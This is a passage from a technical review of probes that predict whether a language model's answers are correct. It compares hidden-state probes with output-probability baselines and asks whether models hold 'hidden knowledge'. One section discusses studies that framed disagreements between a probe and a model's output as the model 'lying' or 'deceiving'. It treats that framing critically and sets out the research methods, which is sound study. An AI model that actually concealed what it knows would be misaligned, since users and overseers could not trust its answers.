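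The quality of the baseline probably matters more. For GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, the logistic probe's advantage on Marks and Tegmark's statements was 0.54. Since AUROC can't exceed 1, the AUROC of GPT-J's "Yes" probability was at most 0.46, no better than guessing. For Gemma4-31B the advantage was 0.45, so the output's AUROC was at most 0.55. The statements cover simple facts, such as which of two numbers is larger, and a recent model with 31 billion parameters should do far better on them. The researchers prompted the model without the chat format that such models normally use and with reasoning turned off, which may have made the "Yes" probability a poor guide to what the model would normally answer.

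Instruction tuning seems to reduce the probe's advantage in the Llama models. On TruthfulQA, the logistic probe's advantage was 0.30 for the base version of Llama-70B and 0.12 for the tuned version. For the 8-billion-parameter models, it was 0.38 for the base version and 0.25 for the tuned version. One explanation is that tuning makes a model's answers to direct questions reflect more of the information stored in the model, which leaves less for a probe to add.

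The comparison was also uneven, because the probes were trained on labelled claims and the output reader wasn't. The researchers argue that training wouldn't have helped the output reader, because it used a single number and an order-preserving recalibration can't change that number's AUROC. They add that a classifier trained on more output features would effectively be a probe.

Li and colleagues' baseline is a counterexample to that last point. It was a classifier trained on many output features but no hidden states, and it left much less for a probe to add. On TruthfulQA, even a classifier trained only on the wording of the claims might learn what popular misconceptions sound like. Without a trained baseline like these, it is unclear how much of the probes' advantage came from the hidden states and how much from having labels.

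The difference between two AUROCs also doesn't measure how much a probe would improve a predictor that already uses the output probabilities. For the base version of Qwen3-8B on RTE, the logistic probe's AUROC was 0.22 lower than the output's, but combining the two could still have worked better than using the output alone. RTE has only 277 claims in total, so the probe had very few examples to learn from.

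### When log-probability predicts correctness

How much a probe can add depends on how well the output probabilities already predict correctness. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested this on models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo3 families with six benchmarks and eight methods of generating text. They measured how the log-probability of a full response correlates with correctness, both across the questions in a benchmark and among repeated responses to the same question.

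Across questions, more probable responses were usually more likely to be correct. This correlation was strongest on MATH500, a set of maths problems, and weaker but mostly positive on science, medical, general knowledge and programming questions. It depended mainly on the benchmark and on whether the model was a base model or had been trained further, and hardly at all on how the model generated its responses. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, the correlation was negative for base models and slightly positive for models with further training.

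Probability was also more informative where models were more accurate. Across benchmarks and methods, accuracy correlated with the strength of the relationship at 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for models with further training. Probabilities are therefore worst at catching errors where errors are most common. A probe could add more on these harder tasks, if the hidden states contain useful information there.

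The correlations overstate how well the probabilities predict whether an individual answer is correct. Zenn and Geiping sorted the responses by log-probability, divided them into ten equal groups and correlated the groups' average log-probability with their accuracy. Suppose accuracy rose linearly with average log-probability, in equal steps from 45% in the least probable group to 55% in the most probable. The correlation would be 1, but the AUROC for individual answers would be only about 0.54.

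Among repeated responses to the same question, the correlation averaged about zero on every benchmark except MATH500, where it was positive. It tended to be higher on questions that the model usually answered correctly. So log-probability may predict correctness across questions largely because it reflects their difficulty. Length could also contribute, since every extra token lowers the total log-probability and harder problems often need longer solutions.

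The negative correlations show another way a baseline can be unfair. If correct answers tend to have lower log-probabilities, the raw log-probability might have an AUROC of 0.35. Reversing the order would give 0.65, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.65 would only match the reversed baseline, though it would seem far better than the raw one. A probe learns from its labels which direction means "correct", so the baseline should learn this too.

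### What a new probe should report

A paper on a new probe should compare three predictors trained on the same answers and tested on the same new questions. One uses the outputs, one the hidden state, and one both. Li and colleagues recommend reporting all three scores and the gain from adding the hidden state to the outputs, because readers who see only the gain can mistake a weak baseline for a good probe. For Llama's multiple-choice answers, when the baseline includes the full response, the scores are 0.769 for the outputs, 0.792 for the hidden state and 0.808 for both, a gain of 0.039. The interval around the gain should come from resampling whole questions, since answers to the same question are not independent.

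The output predictor should have labels to learn from and should include:

- the log-probability of the answer, both in total and per token
- the entropy of the model's next-token distributions
- the answer mass, estimated from enough samples to be reasonably precise
- the probability the model gives to "true" when asked about its own answer
- the text of the question and the full response

Lu's probes tended to follow the model's judgement of its own answer, and in Tran's experiment that judgement held up better under persuasion than the probe did. A probe that beats log-probability alone may therefore only be reading a judgement that the model would state if asked. The same objection applies to claims that models have hidden knowledge.

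The comparison also needs repeating on confident answers alone, because a gain over all answers could come entirely from those the model was unsure about. Li and colleagues planned to break down the recall results by token probability, but a software fault affecting some of the probabilities made that analysis unusable. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* did make the comparison on confident answers, but its only baseline was a single untrained probability. Neither study measured how much a probe adds to a strong, trained baseline when the model is confidently wrong.

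Such a test would need a lot of data. Qwen made 318 errors on Li and colleagues' 1,750 multiple-choice questions, and probably only a minority of those errors were among its most confident answers. The researchers should use the output predictor to choose the confident answers, without looking at the test labels, and report how many of them are wrong. With only a few dozen errors, the interval around the gain could easily be wider than the gain.

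## Do models hold correct answers that their outputs hide?

A model that outputs "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital may still have hidden states that mark "Canberra" as the better answer. Researchers use the term "hidden knowledge" for correct information that a probe can read from hidden states but that the model's output probabilities don't reflect. If models have much of it, correctness probes can read more than the answer a model favours, and a better way of reading models could fix some of their errors without adding new knowledge.

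*Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that linear models trained on a language model's hidden states often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the model's text output did, especially for less common statistics. This held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and a few dozen labelled examples were enough to train the linear models. But a written number is only one sample from the language model's output distribution, so a more accurate estimate from the hidden states doesn't show that the output probabilities lack the information. A test of hidden knowledge has to compare the hidden states with those probabilities.

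### Knowledge as a ranking

Gekhman and colleagues, who compared answers only within the same question, designed such a test. They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a question *q*, they pair every correct answer *a* with every plausible wrong answer *w* and give each answer a score S. Then

K = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, w)) / (total number of pairs).

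A random score gives a K of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if the ranking is perfect and 0 otherwise.

An external score uses only the model's token probabilities, while an internal score can also use its hidden states. The three external scores were the answer's total probability, its length-normalised probability, and P(True), the probability the model assigns to the answer being correct. The internal score was a linear probe. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal score's average K is clearly higher than every external score's.

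One of their examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are Gemma-2-9B's scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Total probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
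| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **0.375** | **0.625** | **1** |

Two correct and four wrong answers make eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, while P(True) ranks five correctly, because a tie counts as a failure. K measures only this ranking, so it doesn't reflect that the probe's highest score is below 0.5. Used as an error detector with the usual cut-off, the probe would reject every answer, including the correct ones.

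For each of about 1,700 questions in the full study, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers and added the model's default answer, plus the reference answer if it was missing. Another language model then graded the answers. The probe had a higher average K than every external score in all 12 combinations of three models and four question types. Its advantage over the best external score was 57% for Gemma-2-9B, 48% for Mistral-7B and 14% for Llama-3-8B, or 40% on average. These are relative differences, so a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%. In a smaller test with 200 samples per question, the advantage for Qwen3-32B was 12.5%.

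P(True) was the best external score in every combination, so the gap remains even when the model is asked whether each answer is correct. This makes the gap stronger evidence than a comparison with log-probability alone would.

The size of the gap is less certain. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but the study tested only three. None of those were trained, while the probe learned from labelled answers to the same four types of question. Gekhman and colleagues call their results a lower bound because a better probe might find more knowledge, but a better external score might also find more, which would shrink the gap. When Li and colleagues gave a trained baseline many kinds of output information, adding hidden states raised its AUROC by only 0.0016 to 0.0596, although their tasks were very different.

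### Answers the model never gives

For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. Gekhman and colleagues added the reference answer to the candidates. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer even though the model had never produced it. For 7.2% of questions, the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

A probe that read only answer mass would score such answers near the bottom, so these cases are some of the best evidence that probes can read something else. Gekhman and colleagues also kept every person, book and company in the test questions and answers out of the probe's training data, so the probe couldn't have learned the facts from its labels.

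Some of these successes could be luck. A random ranking puts one right answer above *n* wrong ones with probability 1/(n + 1), which is 20% for four wrong answers and 1% for 99. The 9% is about a sixth of the questions with no correct sample. That is far above chance if a question has dozens of different wrong answers, but not if it has four or five.

A model can rank answers better than chance without having stored the fact. If it is guessing who someone's spouse is, the correct name might outrank all the sampled guesses just because it fits the country and period. Gekhman and colleagues say that such a model knows the answer "perfectly", but K* would be the same whether the model recalled the fact or only had a good sense of what is plausible.

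### Reading the answer's own tokens

Most probes read the last token of a response, which may come long after the answer. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city…", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) use the term *exact answer tokens* for tokens that, if changed, would change whether the response is correct. They prompted a language model to find these tokens, then trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last one.

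The experiments covered base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The table shows AUROCs for the instruction-tuned versions on trivia, Winobias (sentences that test for gender bias) and maths. The output baseline is the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens. A logit is the raw score that a model converts into a token's probability.

| Score | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, Winobias | Mistral, maths | Llama, trivia | Llama, Winobias | Llama, maths |
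|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit, exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| P(True), exact answer | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Probe, last token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Moving the probe to the exact answer raised its score in every column, by as much as 0.18. The output baseline also improved in most cases when it used only the exact answer, so a comparison that moves only the probe would exaggerate the benefit of hidden states. For Llama, the probe beat the logit by only 0.04 on trivia and 0.06 on maths.

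Orgad and colleagues then trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. They replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with 1 minus its value, to allow for directions that reverse between datasets, so even a probe that had learned nothing useful would tend to score slightly above 0.5. This partly explains why most AUROCs were above 0.5, a result that seemed to support a single truth direction that works for every task.

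Orgad and colleagues found that the transferred probes rarely had a higher AUROC than the lowest-logit baseline, which uses the model's outputs and needs no training. The exceptions were mostly transfers between tasks that need similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions or different tests of common sense. They conclude that models have several skill-specific representations of truthfulness rather than a universal one. A probe that only matches the baseline could still improve predictions when combined with it, but these results give no reason to expect that on a new kind of task.

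Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes on the hidden states to recognise different patterns of answers. The probes were much better at detecting when a model was guessing than when it repeatedly made the same mistake. They identified questions that produced more than ten different answers with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90, but the AUROCs were only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time.

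### Popular misconceptions

The largest gaps between probes and outputs come from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* reports AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 for linear probes on 11 models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Qwen2.5-14B. On four of these models, it also reports AUROCs for three output scores, P(True), token entropy and semantic entropy, which reached only 0.44 to 0.64. For Qwen2-7B, the probe reached 0.94, compared with 0.64 for the best output score.

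The advantage almost disappeared on other datasets. On science questions, common-sense questions and factual claims to verify, Qwen2-7B's P(True) had AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95, compared with 0.91 to 0.97 for a classifier that measures a hidden state's distance from the averages for correct and wrong answers. The researchers therefore say they are not claiming that internal signals are generally better.

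*The Confidence Manifold* attributes the gap on TruthfulQA to models that confidently assert the wrong answer, so that any score based on outputs reflects the model's belief. That is plausible, but the probes also had an advantage because they trained on labelled answers to other TruthfulQA questions, while the output scores had no training. The probes also read answers that came with the benchmark, not the model's own, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that clues in the wording alone separate many of the true answers from the false ones. The paper does rule out answer length as such a clue, since length alone gave an AUROC of only 0.54.

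Probes trained only on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on the other three datasets. If they had learned to detect truth, they should also have worked on science questions. Training on several datasets at once raised the average AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models. The hidden states therefore contain information that is useful across tasks, but training a probe on misconceptions alone isn't enough to extract it.

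The researchers also added the probe's direction to Qwen2-7B's hidden states while the model answered TruthfulQA questions. The error rate fell from 56% to 52% with the strongest push towards "correct", and rose to 61% with the strongest push the other way. Random directions had almost no effect. So the probe's direction influences the model's answers, but strengthening it corrected few of the errors.

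### A paper that changed its title

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) made one of the boldest claims for hidden states. They built a difference-of-means probe from 50 questions with known answers and used its direction to choose answers to new multiple-choice questions. Across five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this method scored 38.1 to 51.8 percentage points higher on TruthfulQA than choosing the option with the highest average log-probability, and up to 32.0 points higher on factual benchmarks. The paper is now titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which is close to the opposite of its original message.

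The early version used the same weak baseline as Yu and colleagues, which scores each option without showing the model the others. The 32-point gain was for Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, where the baseline got 48% and the hidden-state direction got 80%. Yu and colleagues trained a probe on the base version of this model using only wrong answers, and it got 78% on the same benchmark. A probe that reads only the model's preferences could therefore produce most of this gain.

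On TruthfulQA, most of the gain depended on labelled examples from TruthfulQA itself. In the three smallest models, a direction learned from ARC-Challenge improved on the baseline by only 5 to 13 points. Directions learned from different benchmarks were nearly perpendicular in most cases, which fits Orgad and colleagues' finding that probes transfer poorly between tasks. Armstrong and colleagues also used the ARC direction to choose among a model's own answers to trivia questions. The chosen answers were correct 35.3% of the time, slightly less often than the model's default answers (36.0%).

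### Three kinds of disagreement

Some early papers described a gap between a probe and a model's output as a kind of lie. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, tested whether the pattern of disagreements supported this. They compared linear probes with output probabilities on GPT2-XL and GPT-J and distinguished three cases:

- **Confabulation:** the output is confident and wrong, while the probe is unsure.
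- **Deception:** the output is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. Liu and colleagues use the word only because earlier papers did, and don't claim that the models intend to mislead.
- **Heterogeneity:** the probe does better on some questions and the output does better on others.

Only deception looks like a model holding the right answer and giving another, but a probe can also be more accurate than the model's outputs when the model confabulates. Suppose a model says "yes" with 90% confidence to 100 questions, and "yes" is right for 50 of them. A probe that gives the right answer a probability of 0.55 on 60 of the questions and 0.45 on the other 40 gets 60 right, ten more than the model, without being confident about any of them.

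These were the accuracies on BoolQ, SciQ and CREAK, a set of true and false claims:

| Dataset and model | Output | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% |
| BoolQ, GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| SciQ, GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% |
| SciQ, GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CREAK, GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% |
| CREAK, GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that better calibration on uncertain answers largely explains the probes' advantage, though they don't give a percentage. On BoolQ and SciQ, the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse, and confident disagreements between the two were rare. Only CREAK had a substantial number of "deception" cases, and the probe also made many errors there.

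Heterogeneity makes it useful to combine the probe's probability with the output's. A weighted average of the two was more accurate than the probe alone in four of the six cases, and raised GPT-J's accuracy on SciQ from 88.6% to 90.5%, so the output must have contained information that the probe had missed.

Part of the probe's advantage also comes from training on labels. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs, its outputs beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK, but were 1.7 points worse on BoolQ. The models are old and each test used a single prompt format, so the proportions may not hold for current models. The three categories are still useful because a probe's average accuracy doesn't show which category its successes fall into.

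### A misplaced cut-off

A model that says "yes" to nearly everything gets about half of a balanced test right, however well its probabilities separate true claims from false ones. This could explain an accuracy near 50%, like that of the outputs on CREAK. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found an extreme case in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They gave Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half each had a single change in meaning. The model answered YES every time. Yet a probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even for logical structures the probe had not been trained on.

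Most of this seemingly hidden information was also in the output. Villuri and colleagues subtracted the logit for NO from the logit for YES, and this margin had an AUROC of 0.887 without training. A model outputs YES whenever the margin is above zero. If the margins are 9 and 7 for two valid conclusions and 5 and 3 for two invalid ones, it would output YES for all four, but a cut-off of 6 would classify them all correctly.

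Moving the cut-off to a value fitted to other logical structures raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 50% to 81%. Including four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly by shifting the margins so that zero became a sensible cut-off. The probe's AUROC was 0.076 higher than the margin's for Qwen3-0.6B, but only 0.008 higher for Qwen3-8B.

Villuri and colleagues use the comparison to separate three explanations for why a model answers at chance. In *miscalibration*, the margin ranks the answers well but the cut-off is in the wrong place. In *concealment*, a probe ranks them well but the margin doesn't. In *absence*, neither does. They tested this on a task in which an ant moves around a grid and the model judges a claim about where the ant ends up. On long paths, the margin had an AUROC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so neither ranked the answers much better than chance. On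 short paths, the margin had 0.59 and the probe 0.70, which suggests that the hidden states contained some information that didn't reach the output.

A misplaced cut-off can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' gap, because K depends only on the order of the scores, which moving a cut-off doesn't change. The tasks also differed, since Villuri and colleagues' prompts contained everything needed to find the answer, while Gekhman and colleagues' questions required the model to recall facts. Villuri and colleagues' result is a good reason to distrust any claim of hidden knowledge based on comparing a probe with a model's yes-or-no answers, but not to dismiss claims based on ranking.

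### What a model can detect after answering

The log-probability of an answer comes from the process that chose it, so it's a poor way to detect errors in that choice. A hidden state just after the answer can draw on both the question and the finished answer. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, studied the hidden state at that position in Gemma 3 27B. The model answered 7,227 trivia questions and stated its confidence. In a separate prompt, it then saw its answer, judged whether that answer was correct, and answered the question again. The probes read the hidden state at the line break after the answer, before the instruction to judge it.

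The model accepted 68% of its wrong answers and rejected the rest. Log-probability did no better than chance at predicting which wrong answers it would reject (AUROC 0.481), while the model's stated confidence reached 0.737 and the probe reached 0.958. The hidden state therefore contains an assessment of the answer that is largely separate from the answer's probability.

But this probe predicts what the model will say about its answer, and what the model says can be wrong. The model would give the same assessment if asked, so the result is stronger evidence that log-probability is an incomplete measure of belief than that the model has hidden knowledge.

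Another test came closer to hidden knowledge. The model changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. A predictor that combined log-probability, stated confidence and the strength of the model's verdict didn't predict which new answers would be right (AUROC 0.475), while the probe did so with some success (0.614). For wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the predictor scored 0.568 and the probe 0.774. The probe may not have read the right answer, since a sign that the model knows the subject well would also help. Kumaran and colleagues report that the result held after they controlled for a separate probe's estimate of whether the model knew the answer. None of their baselines used the probability of the new answer, which might also have predicted whether that answer was right.

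They also showed that the model can use this hidden state. Scrambling the answer's tokens almost eliminated Gemma's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break in just one layer recovered about 74% of that ability. Removing only the state at the line break had no effect, apparently because the answer's last token carries much of the same information.

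### Errors in earlier steps

A model can also fail to mention an error that a probe can reliably detect in its hidden states. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong one. They tested Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, as well as Qwen3-4B with and without extended reasoning. Linear probes distinguished clean from corrupted contexts with AUROCs above 0.98 in all five cases, while the highest AUROC from any output signal was 0.694. Without extended reasoning, the models never hedged their answers.

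When Goel and colleagues left one of five error types, such as off-by-one results, out of the training data, the probes still detected it with AUROCs above 0.91, so they weren't just recognising the kinds of mistake they were trained on. But the correct result follows from numbers in the prompt, so detecting the error requires the model to check a calculation rather than recall a fact that its outputs don't reveal.

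Goel and colleagues used the same probes to predict whether the corruption would make the final answer wrong, and the probes performed at chance, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.53. They conclude that detecting an error is different from predicting failure. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because they didn't train a new probe to predict failure, and because they counted a failure only if the model solved the clean version of the problem and got the corrupted version wrong. The models solved at most 31% of the clean problems, so many of the "non-failures" were probably wrong answers too. A probe could have been at chance on this test and still have distinguished right final answers from wrong ones.

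Replacing the corrupted result with a newly generated one cut the share of corrupted problems that the probe flagged from 96–100% to 32–39%. The probe had detected real information, but acting on it in this way didn't improve the model's accuracy.

### Information that other models share

If a model has hidden knowledge of its own, a probe on its hidden states should predict its errors better than a probe on another model's. But in Villuri and colleagues' logic task, a probe on Phi-3.5-mini's hidden states separated the same valid and invalid conclusions better than a probe on Qwen3-0.6B's own, with an AUROC of 0.990 versus 0.964. Earlier, Tan and colleagues found that a small Llama model's hidden states were almost as useful for detecting Qwen2.5-7B's errors as Qwen's own.

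Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that such comparisons can hide private information. They trained probes on the hidden state at the end of a question to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-2-9B would answer it correctly. On full test sets, probes trained on another model's hidden states usually predicted this about as well as probes trained on the model's own. But any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems, so a probe could predict one model's success from signs that the other would succeed.

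To remove this shortcut, they tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states now gave better predictions in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by about 5%. The advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew in later ones, which is consistent with recalling facts from memory. On maths problems, there was no consistent advantage at any layer.

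This is good evidence that hidden states contain some private information about factual recall. The size of the advantage is harder to interpret, because the test puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. If that probe uses signs that its own model will succeed, those signs give the wrong prediction on every question where the two models disagree. The probes also used only the question, so they could detect that a model was about to fail without any information about the right answer.

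## Does a probe help choose among several answers to the same question?

A probe that reads only the question gives every answer the same score, so it can't help choose among them. Probes that also read the answer often have a milder form of this problem, because most of the variation in their scores still comes from the question. Such a probe can have a high AUROC and still be useless for choosing among answers to the same question.

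### Splitting the score

We can split any probe's score for an answer *a* to a question *q* into two parts:

s(q, a) = d(q) + m(q, a).

Here d(q) is the average score of all the answers to that question, and m(q, a) is how far this answer's score lies above or below that average. If harder questions get lower scores, *d* acts as a measure of difficulty. For a linear probe, with h̄ as the average hidden state over the answers to the question,

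w·h + b = (w·h̄ + b) + w·(h − h̄),

where the part in the first brackets is *d* and the rest is *m*. When we compare two answers to the same question, *d* cancels, so the choice depends only on *m*.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which *m* is zero. A model answers two questions ten times each, getting nine answers right on the first and one on the second. Every answer to the first question scores 1, and every answer to the second scores 0. The AUROC is 0.9 over all 20 answers but 0.5 within each question, because all ten answers to a question have the same score.

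Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula:

AUROC = λ·(AUROC within questions) + (1 − λ)·(AUROC between questions),

where λ is the share of correct-wrong pairs in which both answers belong to the same question. In the example, λ is 0.18. In a realistic test set it is much smaller, because each answer has far more possible partners among the other questions than within its own.

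Zhou and colleagues found that same-question pairs made up about 1% of all pairs for five reasoning models on maths and science benchmarks. They scored each response by the model's certainty about its tokens, using the gap between the logits of the most likely and the 20th most likely token. This score measures output confidence and doesn't come from a probe, but the same arithmetic applies to probes. The AUROC was 0.583 for pairs from the same question, 0.801 for pairs from different questions, and 0.799 overall. Even a perfect ranking within every question would have raised the overall figure only to about 0.803. If a test set has one answer per question, it has no same-question pairs, so the AUROC can't show whether a probe helps choose among answers to the same question.

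### What the question alone reveals

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, measured how well a probe can do before any answer exists. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each question and built a difference-of-means probe to predict whether the model would answer correctly. As a baseline, they trained a logistic regression on a numerical summary of the question's text from a separate OpenAI model. Both learned from TriviaQA. These are their AUROCs on new trivia questions, on questions about which country a city is in, and on the maths problems in GSM8K:

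| Model | Trivia, probe | Trivia, text | Cities, probe | Cities, text | GSM8K, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

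On trivia, the question's text was a better predictor than the hidden state for five of the six models. The probe did better on cities, so it had learned something about what each model knows, which may include how familiar the model is with a city's name. But all of these scores reflect only *d*. A probe on finished trivia answers with an AUROC of 0.8 may have learned nothing that distinguishes one answer from another to the same question.

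Bulut scored each solution by the share of other attempts at the same problem that were correct, and used this score to predict correctness without the hidden states or the question. On 192,315 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, the score had an AUROC of 0.873, even though 92% of the problems had only one other attempt.

Bulut then reconstructed a published probe that predicts success from the first few tokens of a solution, using R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 128 maths problems with 256 solutions each. At the fourth token, the probe had an AUROC of 0.849 across problems, close to the published 0.84. Within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong solutions, its AUROC was 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527). A new probe, trained on hidden states with each problem's average removed to leave only the differences between attempts, reached 0.556 at best. The published figure was therefore no evidence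 that the probe could tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same problem. A probe on a finished answer might still succeed, since four tokens contain very little of a solution.

### Three wrong answers and two right ones

Suppose a model answers the question about Australia's capital five times and says "Sydney" three times and "Canberra" twice. The estimated answer masses are 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose also that the part of the probe's score that varies between answers is a mixture of mass and truth:

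m(q, a) = α·mass(a) + β·c(a) + constant,

where c(a) is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The weights α and β show how strongly the score responds to each. Leaving out the constant, "Sydney" gets 0.6α − β and "Canberra" gets 0.4α + β.

If β is zero and α is positive, the probe chooses the majority's wrong answer, "Sydney". It chooses "Canberra" only if β is more than a tenth of α. If the model had said "Sydney" four times out of five, β would have to be more than three tenths of α. So a probe can contain some information about truth and still choose the majority answer whenever the majority is large enough. The answer-basin experiments described earlier suggest that α is often substantial. When the majority is right, a probe that reads mass will choose correctly, but counting the answers would give the same result.

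Real scores also vary among samples that give the same answer. This favours the majority too, because three wrong samples have more chances than two right ones to get the highest score. As a rough model, suppose the probe picks one sample at random, and each right sample is *k* times as likely to be picked as each wrong one. A right sample then beats a wrong one with probability k/(k + 1), which is the within-question AUROC. If the AUROC is 0.65, *k* is about 1.86, and the probe picks "Canberra" 55% of the time, compared with 40% for a random choice. If three samples had said "Canberra" and two "Sydney", the probe would pick "Canberra" 74% of the time, while a majority vote would always pick it. Compared with a majority vote, a weak probe can therefore lose as much on questions the majority gets right as it gains on the others.

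### How much of the score varies between answers

An AUROC of 0.65 is realistic for a probe that ranks answers to the same question. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses to each of 1,000 questions from each of four factual datasets, using the reasoning models Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. Their linear probe read the hidden state between the model's reasoning and its final answer. The within-question AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral, no better than ranking answers by how often they appeared among the samples. On every dataset, it was 0.07 to 0.24 lower than the AUROC over the answers to all questions. Choosing the sample with the highest probe score gave a correct answer about as often as a majority vote.

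This probe may have been limited by reading the hidden state before the model had written the final answer. Zhou and colleagues found that certainty over the opening tokens of a response already reflected the question's difficulty, while the weaker information about which response was right was concentrated near the end. The training data may also matter. Xi and colleagues pooled answers to many questions, so their probe could use difficulty to predict correctness. Gekhman and colleagues trained on pairs of answers to the same question, which difficulty can't tell apart, and their probes ranked answers within questions much better than output scores did.

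Good calibration doesn't imply a useful *m*. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. Scoring every answer to an easy question 0.95 and every answer to a hard one 0.05 is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help choose among answers to the same question. In their experiments with output scores from nine models, the best-calibrated method, which asked the model to rate its own answer as 0 or 1, ranked the right answer above the wrong one in only 52.2% of same-question pairs. P(True) was less well calibrated but did so in 62.3%.

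Comparing the two kinds of AUROC exaggerates the difference somewhat. A within-question test needs questions with both right and wrong answers, so it leaves out those a model always gets right or always gets wrong, which are the easiest to tell apart by difficulty. Zhou and colleagues checked this by measuring how well a model's average certainty on each question ranks the questions by its accuracy. The measure was 0.740 on all questions and 0.666 on those with mixed results. The remaining gap between 0.666 and the within-question AUROC of 0.615 was consistent with no difference.

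### The looped model with difficulty held fixed

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* is one of the few studies to test the same probe both on answers to different questions and on several answers to the same question. It used Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters. Most of the questions were logic puzzles that gave some facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown.

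Length was a problem in an early version of the test, which used the text up to the final-answer line. On 170 GSM8K problems, length alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.687, compared with 0.569 for token confidence. The two together reached 0.731, and adding hidden states raised this to 0.797. But the 224-token limit had cut many solutions short. On 600 other problems, only 61% of answers were marked correct under that limit, while 94% of readable answers were correct with a limit of 448 tokens. Many of the "errors" were therefore unfinished answers or correct ones that the marking had missed.

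The later tests used the same number of tokens from every answer and included only answers that had not yet reached a conclusion. On the first set of puzzles, the probe's AUROC was far higher than that of token confidence, but only 0.07 higher than that of two features of the question, the number of proof steps and the prompt length.

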